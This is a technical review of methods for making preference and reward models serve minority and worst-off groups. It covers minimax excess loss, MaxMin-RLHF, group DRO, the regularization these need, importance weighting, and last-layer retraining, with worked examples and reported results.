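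Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a small example to show the difference between minimizing the highest loss and minimizing the highest excess loss. One source always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must guess either 0.3 or 0.6 for both sources, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing 0.3 gives losses of 0.04 and 0.29, and guessing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimizing the highest loss selects 0.6, although 0.25 of the second source's loss is unavoidable noise. The excess loss is how much a guess loses beyond the better guess for that source. It is at most 0.21 for 0.6 and at most 0.03 for 0.3, so minimizing the highest excess selects 0.3.

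Minimizing the maximum excess loss also has a weakness, and Agarwal and Zhang give an example of that too. Suppose the lowest attainable losses for two groups are 0 and 0.40. Model X has losses of 0.50 and 0.90, and model Y has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The rule selects X because its maximum excess is 0.50, against 0.51 for Y. Compared with Y, X lowers the first group's loss by only 0.01 and raises the second group's by 0.50. This happens because the rule compares the first group's loss with that of a model that suits that group perfectly but is terrible for the other.

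The lowest attainable loss is also hard to know. He and colleagues estimate the excess over it directly from the gradient $g$ and the curvature $H$ of the loss, as $\tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1}g$. If the loss is quadratic, this equals the excess exactly, even when the lowest loss is unknown. When they used this estimate in place of the loss, their image models kept most of their accuracy on the clean tasks.

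A reward model that gives each response a single score may be unable to reach $H(p)$. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes annotators who together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. Matching these choices takes a score margin of 0.69 for each pair, but the margins around a loop must add up to zero. The best reward model therefore gives all three responses the same score, with a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.64. Training cannot remove this difference, so the group would keep gaining weight if its loss were compared with $H(p)$. A fairer baseline is the loss of another reward model trained only on that group, since that model has the same limitation.

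### AutoMixAlign

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, use such specialists to balance tasks in DPO:

1. Train a specialist model on each task's preference pairs alone.
2. Record the specialist's loss on every pair.
3. Train a general model on all the tasks, giving more weight to the tasks where it is furthest behind the specialists.

With $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the general model's loss on pair $i$ and $\ell_i(\theta_g)$ for the specialist's, the objective is

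$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}\max\{\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta_g),\,0\}$$

The inner maximum clips the excess at zero, so a pair stops influencing training once the general model does as well on it as the specialist. One version of the method multiplies each task's loss by the task's weight, and the other draws more pairs from tasks with higher weights.

The researchers tested both on Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with data for chat, coding and safety. The table shows average benchmark scores.

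| Method | Chat and coding | Chat and safety | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the combined data | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| DPO with equal sampling of tasks | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 39.4 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

The headline improvement of 9.42 points is reweighting's gain over equal sampling on all three tasks, where equal sampling did unusually badly. The gain over DPO on the combined data is 3.4 points on the same tasks. On chat and safety, both versions beat equal sampling by less than a point. Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model for each method, so differences this small could be chance.

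Their ablations help to show where the gain comes from. These are the average scores on all three tasks for models trained by sampling:

| | Ordinary loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive sampling | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Either change alone gives most of the improvement. Clipping probably helps by preventing overfitting, since without it the general model's loss on the coding data fell below the specialist's within half an epoch. None of the experiments varied the amount of label noise, so they don't test the main argument for excess loss.

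The method takes twice as many model updates as one DPO run, regardless of the number of tasks. Resampling can use those updates better than reweighting. In a test with one safety task of 10,000 pairs and ten coding tasks of 250 pairs each, reweighting drew only an eleventh of its samples from the safety task and reached at most 90% non-toxic responses, while resampling reached nearly 100%.

Corrado and colleagues list reward models among the possible next uses of AutoMixAlign, but the specialists' losses could cause problems there. AutoMixAlign measures these losses on the specialists' own training pairs. A specialist that has memorized its wrong labels has a loss far below the noise floor, so the noise counts as excess loss again. Training the specialist on half the pairs and scoring the other half avoids this. A specialist trained on a very small group does poorly on held-out pairs, which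 makes the group's excess loss look too small.

The floor is hardest to estimate for groups defined by a bias. A specialist trained only on length-conflicting pairs can order every one of them correctly by choosing the shorter response. Its loss is then close to zero however noisy the labels are, so subtracting it has almost no effect. Fresh annotations are more informative about label noise. If each label is independently right 95% of the time, two annotators agree on 90.5% of pairs, and at 65% they agree on 54.5%. A few hundred pairs with second labels are enough for a rough estimate of each group's floor.

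### When groups want opposite responses

Suppose 80% of annotators firmly prefer response A to a prompt and the other 20% firmly prefer response B. As in the earlier 90/10 example, average-loss training follows the majority. It favors A by a margin of about 1.39, which gives the majority a loss of 0.22 and the minority a loss of 1.61. Worst-group training again sets the margin to zero, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69.

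Reinforcement learning makes the difference much larger. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds of A over B by $4^{10}$, or about a million. The minority then almost never gets the response it prefers. A margin of zero leaves the odds unchanged, so if the original model wrote both responses equally often, half the users in each group get the response they dislike.

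Minimizing the highest excess loss does not resolve the conflict. If one group always chooses A and the other always chooses B, the lowest loss each group can reach is zero, and the best margin is still zero. If instead one group chooses A 95% of the time and the other chooses B 65% of the time, minimizing the highest excess loss gives a margin of 0.75 in favor of A, while minimizing the highest loss still gives zero. The group that chooses more consistently gets more influence. This is reasonable if the less consistent group has a milder preference, but not if its members chose carelessly or disagree with each other.

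### Letting the score depend on the group

Giving the two groups different scores is often better, either through separate reward models or through one that takes the group as an input, as in GR-DPO. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user who prefer different responses. Each type values its favorite response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average value of 0.5, while one that is given the user's type can reach 1.

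Conditioning a reward model on the user's group makes sense when the groups disagree about the same prompts, each has enough data, and the user's group is known. If the groups mainly ask about different subjects, a shared model can already learn different standards from the prompts. Conditioning on the group also means that a person whose tastes are unusual for that group gets scores based on other people's preferences.

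People belong to several groups at once, and training a separate model for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 models. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by keeping a distribution over responses for each group and combining the distributions for the groups a user belongs to. The data they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. Their method learns which responses to give rather than learning a reward model.

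One paper compares the value each group gets with what it would get from the best fixed policy for that group, which is similar in spirit to excess loss. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group would have got 1.08 times as much value from its own best policy as it got from the paper's method. For a method that ignores groups, the ratio was 1.28.

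### MaxMin-RLHF

Sometimes one language model has to serve everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the reward model that best fits the pooled choices, and $\phi_u^*$ those of the one that best fits group $u$. If the reward is a linear function of features with length at most $D$, then

$$\lVert \phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

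$\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. For an 80/20 split, the bound is four times as large for the minority as for the majority, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce it. A second theorem gives a similar lower bound on the reward the group loses when a language model trains on the pooled reward.

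"Impossibility" is a strong word for theorems that prove only that some gap exists, and that gap could be small. Any single language model, including the one the paper's own method produces, will also fall short of what is best for at least one of two groups that want different things.

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model $r_u$ to each group, after clustering the annotators if necessary, and trains the language model $\pi$ to maximize the lowest group reward:

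$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model using that group's scores.

The comparison between groups is a weak point because reward scores have no fixed zero point, so adding a constant to one group's scores can make another group the worst-off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) deals with this by assuming a restricted form of reward. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the original language model, but label noise would still distort the result, because noisy choices produce small differences between reward scores. A group with 65% consistent labels would appear to gain about a fifth as much as one with 95%, and could remain the worst-off group however well the model served it.

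Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2 writing movie reviews. 80% of the users wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. These aims are compatible, so this problem was easier than the one with opposed groups.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated users with contrasting tastes and judged responses from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. The table shows win rates against the original model, averaged over three pairs of groups.

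| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group 2 times larger | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, first group 10 times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The method seems to protect the second group without hurting the first, but the fair comparison is with the second row, because the MaxMin reward models apparently trained on equal numbers of users from each group. The second group's advantage in that comparison is 4.3 points. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points before averaging.

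### Sharing features when a group is small

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the movie review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect minorities, served the minority worse as its share fell, and the groups came close to parity only at about 20%. This is probably because each group's reward model learns only from that group's pairs. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the reward model for a 1% minority would have only 100 to learn from.

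The alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, splits each group's reward parameters into two parts, $\theta_u = Bw_u$. The matrix $B$ turns the language model's internal state into $K$ features and is trained on preference pairs from all groups. The weights $w_u$ determine how much each feature matters to group $u$. With an internal state of 1,000 numbers and 16 features, the minority's own pairs have to determine only 16 weights instead of 1,000. The language model then trains on the lowest group reward, as before.

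The table shows the average score the responses would get under the minority's true preferences. The second task is grade-school math, where the minority mostly wanted the model to ask guiding questions and the majority mostly wanted brief answers.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
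| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On the reviews, shared features helped at every minority share. On the math problems, they helped at shares up to 10%, but separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%. This makes sense because a group with enough data has less to gain from the others. However, the MaxMin score in math was higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

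Mukherjee and colleagues also derive an error bound that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's. The bound looks too optimistic for these experiments, which had two groups and at least two features. Each group could therefore use its own feature, and the minority's feature would again depend only on the minority's pairs.

### Shrinking individual estimates

*PEBS* borrows strength in a simpler way, without retraining the reward model. It predicts person $j$'s rating of a response on a 100-point scale as $\alpha_j r + \beta_j$, where $r$ is the reward model's score. It first estimates the slope and offset from that person's ratings, then moves each estimate toward the population average. The person's own estimate gets the weight

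$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of the person's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 4, a person's own estimate is 8, $\tau^2 = 4$ and $V_j = 12$. The weight is 0.25 and the final slope is 5. With four times as many ratings, $V_j$ falls to 3 and the slope becomes 6.3.

On PRISM, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the gain over a single line comes from fitting each person separately. Demographic groups could not have replaced the individual estimates, because only gender, of six attributes, had a significant effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. However, with reward models trained on coherence ratings, the method made predictions worse on two of three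 base models with a Llama-style design.

The main limitation for worst-group accuracy is that accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 68.3%. A line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, so this kind of shrinkage cannot help a person whose preferences the reward model gets backward. Shrinking group-specific reward parameters could help, because those parameters can change the order. A developer could also shrink the loss estimates that set the group weights, so that a few unrepresentative pairs do not make a tiny group look like the worst one.

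### The worst-off group or the average

The case for maximizing the minimum is clearest when a compromise exists. Suppose a third response, C, is acceptable to both groups in the 80/20 example. These are imaginary values for each response:

| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

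Maximizing the average selects A, and if the groups disagree in this way on every prompt, the same people lose every time. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which would select C. A single worst-group reward model would not necessarily select C. If people always choose the response they prefer, the data record only how they rank the responses, and the model gives A, B and C the same score.

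The egalitarian rule can also require large losses for most people in exchange for a small gain to the worst-off group. It ranks values of 0.31 for everyone above 0.30 for a small group and 0.90 for everyone else. The ranking also depends on how people are divided into groups, since splitting a group in two can create a new worst-off group whose value then determines the ranking.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases the case for averaging on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and society's preferences over uncertain outcomes follow the standard axioms of expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects when every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Someone who accepts them cannot give the worst-off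 extra weight merely for being worst-off, although a large loss still counts for more than a small gain.

But average-loss training does not maximize average utility. Suppose 80% of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.48. If the log-odds of each person's choices are ten times the difference in value, the majority chooses A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. A wins 58% of the choices, so average-loss training scores it higher. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that, at the solution ordinary RLHF reaches, giving more weight to some sources of data could still raise average welfare. The effects cancel only on average across sources. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a good argument for measuring how much people care,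 but a much weaker one for leaving the group weights unchanged.

### Blending the two objectives

Ramesh and colleagues worry that protecting only the worst group could be too conservative and lower average performance, as it can in image and text classifiers. They propose a blend, with fixed group weights $\mu_g$ and a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g$$

If the fixed weights are the expected shares of future data, this objective is the highest expected loss when a share $1-\chi$ of future pairs follows the expected mixture and the rest can come from any group. Group $g$ always keeps a weight of at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$.

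In the example with firm, opposed groups, the blend gives these results:

| $\chi$ | Margin | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.375 or more | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Raising $\chi$ from 0 to 0.1 gives the best trade-off, reducing the minority's loss by 0.34 while increasing the average loss by only 0.02. Raising $\chi$ above 0.375 has no further effect. The choice of $\mu_g$ matters just as much, because with equal weights of 0.5 the margin is zero at every value of $\chi$.

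One way to set $\chi$ is to look at how much the mixture of users or prompts has changed in the past. The blend covers any new mixture in which every group keeps at least a fraction $1-\chi$ of its expected share. For example, if a 50/50 mixture might become 60/40, the shrinking group loses a fifth of its share, so $\chi$ must be at least 0.2. This works for prompt domains, but not for deciding how much a minority of annotators should count, which is a choice about fairness.

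Another way to choose $\chi$ is to decide in advance how much average accuracy to give up, train with several values, and, among those that stay within that limit, keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation pairs. If the groups differ in label noise, the developer should subtract each group's estimated noise floor before taking the maximum. With 100 validation pairs in the smallest group, its accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a difference of a point or two between neighboring values of $\chi$ is no reason to prefer either.

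## Regularization for models that can fit all their data

Group weights, excess losses and blended objectives all depend on a model's losses on its training pairs. An overparameterized model, one large enough to fit every training example, can bring all of these losses close to zero, and the weights then have almost no effect on the training objective.

Suppose a reward model reaches a margin of at least 8 on every training pair. No pair then has a loss above 0.0004. If the mean loss is 0.0001 for the length-aligned group and 0.0003 for the length-conflicting group, group DRO with a weight step size of 0.01 needs about 350,000 updates to make one group's weight twice the other's. On new pairs, the same model might order 85% of the aligned pairs correctly and 55% of the conflicting ones. Each group's loss on new pairs is

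$$L_g^{\text{new}} = L_g^{\text{train}} + \delta_g$$

where $\delta_g$ is the group's generalization gap. Group DRO lowers the highest training loss. Once every training loss is near zero, the gap accounts for the whole failure, and group DRO does not measure the gap.

### Group DRO with and without regularization

Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem in the three classification tasks they used to test group DRO. The smallest group was waterbirds on land in Waterbirds (56 of 4,795 training pictures), blond men in the celebrity photos (1,387 of 162,770), and, in the sentence-pair task, pairs in which one sentence follows from the other despite containing a word like "never" (1,521 of 206,175). They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on the pictures and BERT on the sentences.

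With the usual settings, they trained until the models fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Then they tried two ways to prevent such a close fit. The first was a weight penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for the celebrity photos. The second was early stopping. They trained for 1 epoch instead of 300 for Waterbirds, 1 instead of 50 for the photos and 3 instead of 20 for the sentences. The table shows accuracy on test data.

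| Task | Regularization | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, average-loss training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Celebrity photos | Usual | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
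| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Sentences | Usual | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On the celebrity photos, group DRO had no effect without regularization, but regularization alone lowered accuracy on the worst group. When a model cannot fit all its training data, average-loss training puts the errors in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, average-loss training fitted 40.4% of the worst group's training photos, while group DRO fitted 93.4%. Regularization kept the gap between training and test accuracy small, so most of this difference carried over to new photos. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by roughly 1 to 3 points.

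Some of the results fit this account less well. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat average-loss training by 17 points with the usual settings, although both models fitted every training picture. Two models can fit the same data perfectly and still generalize differently, depending on how they were trained. The same network showed no such benefit on the celebrity photos, so a developer shouldn't count on it. For BERT, which was trained on the sentences, none of the weight penalties tried, from 0.01 to 10, beat having no penalty. BERT is the closest of these models to a reward model, so early stopping looks like a better choice than a weight penalty for reward models.

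Strong regularization may also make finely divided groups more practical. In another test on the celebrity photos, Sagawa's team replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, making 64 groups. With a strong weight penalty, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, about 8 points below its result with the correct groups but 41 points above average-loss training. A preference dataset with a tenth as many examples as the photo dataset might not support so many groups.

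### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, the gaps can differ a lot between groups. In the Waterbirds model trained by group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, and only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add their $1/\sqrt{n}$ estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\left[L_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

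Here $n_g$ is the group's size, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, a group of 100 preference pairs gets an adjustment of $2/10 = 0.20$, and a group of 2,500 pairs gets $2/50 = 0.04$. If the small group has a training loss of 0.50 and the large one 0.60, the adjusted losses are 0.70 and 0.64. The small group now counts as the worst and gains weight until its training loss is 0.16 below the large group's.

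This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On the celebrity photos, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The best value of $C$ for Waterbirds was 2. With $C = 4$, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

The adjustment works only alongside regularization. It is a constant, so it changes the group weights but not the gradient of each group's loss, and a large weight on a near-zero gradient has little effect. The adjustment also assumes that groups of the same size have the same gap, but a group with noisy labels probably has a larger one because the model has more to memorize.

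Tuning $C$ and the penalty requires enough validation examples from the smallest group. Sagawa's team made this easier on Waterbirds by balancing the backgrounds in the validation set, and they warn that tuning would be noisier on a skewed set. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested image classifiers without this balancing and found that the shortage of minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable.

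### Why the weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights can lose their effect as training continues. They trained a small network to classify pictures of cats and dogs, with 5,000 of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test pictures the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, did not. Discarding training pictures from one class had a lasting effect.

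The shape of the Bradley–Terry loss explains why. At a large margin, $-\log\sigma(m)$ is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, so a pair with weight $w$ has a loss of

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

Giving a pair a weight of 256 is therefore the same as subtracting 5.5 from its margin. The subtraction matters a lot when the margin is 6 but hardly at all when it is 500. Nothing in the loss stops the margins from growing, because once a model orders every pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further.

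Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed that in a linear model this process ends with the parameters pointing in the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to their length. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explained why weights cannot change this direction. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and extra copies don't change the smallest margin. Removing examples can change it, which is probably why discarding pictures worked for Byrd and Lipton.

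*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. The proof requires the training error to reach zero and the weights to settle at values above zero. The paper also covers the squared loss, under which the outputs have fixed targets and don't grow forever. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every example exactly, so the weights affect how training gets there but not the final parameters. In a test with six images of handwritten digits, average-loss training, inverse-size weighting and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. GR-IPO also uses a squared loss, which would not solve the problem by itself.

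Zhai's team then added a penalty on the squared distance between the parameters and their starting values. For a very wide network with the squared loss, they proved that if the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the digit test, a penalty of 0.1 made no difference, while a penalty of 10 kept the training loss above zero and led the three methods to different parameters. This suggests that if a penalty has not visibly worsened the fit to the training data, it is probably too weak to make the group weights matter.

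A penalty also makes the weights harder to interpret. Byrd and Lipton point out that a weight's effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to how much a group should count.

### How far the theory applies

These proofs describe linear models or extremely wide networks after very long training, and real training may stop far short of that point. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained only the last layer of several classifiers and compared it with the theoretical endpoint. The layer had not converged after ten times the usual number of steps. The theoretical bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $\log\log t/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the bound by only about a third.

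Byrd and Lipton's results also suggest that weights could still have an effect in short training runs. When they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, the models with the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. The effect of the weights began to fade only long after the models had reached perfect training accuracy. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), Xu's team found that when training length is finite, weights can still improve generalization by changing the margins and by making the training data more like the target data.

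Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite large benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat average-loss training even with early stopping. Those benchmarks include many kinds of distribution shift besides changes in group proportions, so their results are more a reason to keep expectations modest than a reason to reject group weights.

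Wang and colleagues make a different objection. They blame the exponential tail of the loss and replace it with one that falls more slowly. In their experiments the loss was, in its simplest form,

$$\ell(m) = \begin{cases} \log(1+e^{-m})/\log(1+e^{-1}) & m < 1\\ 1/m & m \ge 1\end{cases}$$

At a margin of 10, this loss is 0.1, compared with 0.00005 for the Bradley–Terry loss. A weight of $w$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w$, which matters just as much at a margin of 500 as at 5. In the setting the paper analyzes, if one class has ten times as many examples as the other, the rare class needs a weight of about 1,000, the cube of the ratio.

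Wang's team tested the loss on cats and dogs and on a small sample of the celebrity photos, in which the smallest group had 33 examples. They trained without regularization until the networks fitted every example. With weights, the new loss gave test accuracy up to 9 points higher than the ordinary loss. On the photos, combining it with group DRO gave worst-group accuracy 8 points higher than another loss designed for imbalanced data. When they stopped training early, the ordinary loss matched the new one on the photos but not on the cats and dogs. For a reward model, a loss with a more slowly decaying tail would have a drawback, because the margin would no longer be the log-odds of the human choice.

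Another option is to require larger margins for small groups. Zhai and colleagues note that multiplying a group's scores by a constant changes the solution that training reaches, while adding a constant changes only how training gets there. This agrees with the calculation above, in which applying a weight is equivalent to adding a constant to the margin.

### Retraining the last layer

Freezing most of a model is a simpler way to limit what it can memorize. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposes training a classifier normally, then retraining only its last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not hold. The idea is that the network has learned useful features as well as the shortcut, but its last layer relies too much on the shortcut.

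To apply this to a reward model, let $h(x,y)$ be the internal state that the last layer reads. A developer could then proceed as follows:

1. Train a reward model with average loss and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take held-out preference pairs and keep equal numbers from each group, such as 300 length-aligned and 300 length-conflicting pairs.
3. Compute the difference $d = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$ for each pair.
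4. Fit a new weight vector $v$ by minimizing the mean of $-\log\sigma(v\cdot d)$ plus a weight penalty.

The penalty in step 4 is necessary because the last layer alone can be overparameterized. If $h$ has 4,096 dimensions, $v$ has more weights than there are pairs. As long as the 600 difference vectors are linearly independent, some $v$ orders every pair correctly, even if the labels are random. Qiao and colleagues also add such a penalty to their last-layer method, partly so that the example weights have an effect.

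Earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the initial training and the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and toxic comments, the retrained model's worst-group accuracy closely tracked that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance, with correlations above 0.9. So the gain comes mainly from the balance, and the method's main advantages are that it needs group labels for only a small set and takes little compute. On the standard data for the sentence task, average-loss training had higher worst-group accuracy than any version of last-layer retraining they compared.

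The groups do not need to be exactly balanced. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the balanced sets used by four last-layer methods with unbalanced sets of the same size. Worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or improved on Waterbirds and the celebrity photos. This could save money when examples from one group are expensive to collect.

*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) argues that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer, and reports significant gains from selecting features from all layers rather than only the last. A reward model that judges answers mainly by length could lose information in the same way, since its training gives it little reason to preserve the details that make a short answer correct.

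Other recent work changes the features. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, average the embeddings of each group. On Waterbirds, the difference between the averages for landbirds on land and landbirds on water gives a direction for the background, and the difference between the averages for landbirds and waterbirds on the same background gives a direction for the bird. Their penalty discourages the classifier from using the background direction and encourages it to use the bird direction. Worst-group accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 78.6% for group DRO.

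That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Park's team took the group DRO figure from an earlier benchmark, and Idrissi's and Sagawa's teams got much better results from group DRO on the same dataset. Tuning, including the amount of regularization, seems to matter about as much as the choice of method.

Delzer and Bender found that methods using explanations of a classifier's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent of these methods adds edited pictures to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. A developer could try something similar with preference pairs by padding or shortening a response without changing its content.

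### Settings for a reward model

No published study appears to combine any of these remedies with group DRO on an explicit reward model. The table lists the closest evidence for each setting.

| Setting | Evidence with group weights | Evidence on reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer epochs | Large gains for image classifiers and BERT | Less overfitting, but no results by group |
| Lower learning rate | No separate test known | No results by group known |
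| Stronger weight decay | Gains for image classifiers and one Llama model, none for BERT | None known |
| Low-rank adapters | None known | In common use, but no results by group |
| Retrained last layer | Gains for classifiers | A related edit in *BiasReducer* led to shorter answers |
| Slower-falling loss | Gains for image classifiers | None known |
| Margin limits | None known | None known |

Before changing any of these settings, a developer should compare each group's accuracy on training pairs and held-out pairs. If the model orders 99% of the conflicting pairs correctly in training but only 55% of new ones, it has memorized the training pairs and needs regularization. If the figures are 60% and 55%, stronger regularization is unlikely to help, and the group may need more weight or cleaner labels. If repeated annotation suggests that about 85% of a group's labels are right, training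 accuracy well above 85% also means the model has memorized wrong labels.

**Epochs and learning rate.** Early stopping takes the least compute to test, because a developer can save the model at several points in one run and compare worst-group accuracy on held-out pairs. Choosing by average loss can mislead. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that in DPO the version with the lowest held-out loss did not produce the best responses. A lower learning rate moves the parameters less in the same number of steps, so it should act much like early stopping. Sagawa's team changed the learning rate along with the penalty to keep training stable, so their results don't isolate the learning rate's effect.

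**Weight decay.** The evidence for language models is mixed. Fodeh and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with their version of group DRO on a clinical labeling task. Held-out loss fell in all nine groups, and its range across groups narrowed from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. In other runs, the same values could have almost no effect. AdamW, a common optimizer, multiplies each parameter by $1-\alpha\lambda$ at every step, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this shrinks the parameters by only about 1% over a thousand steps.

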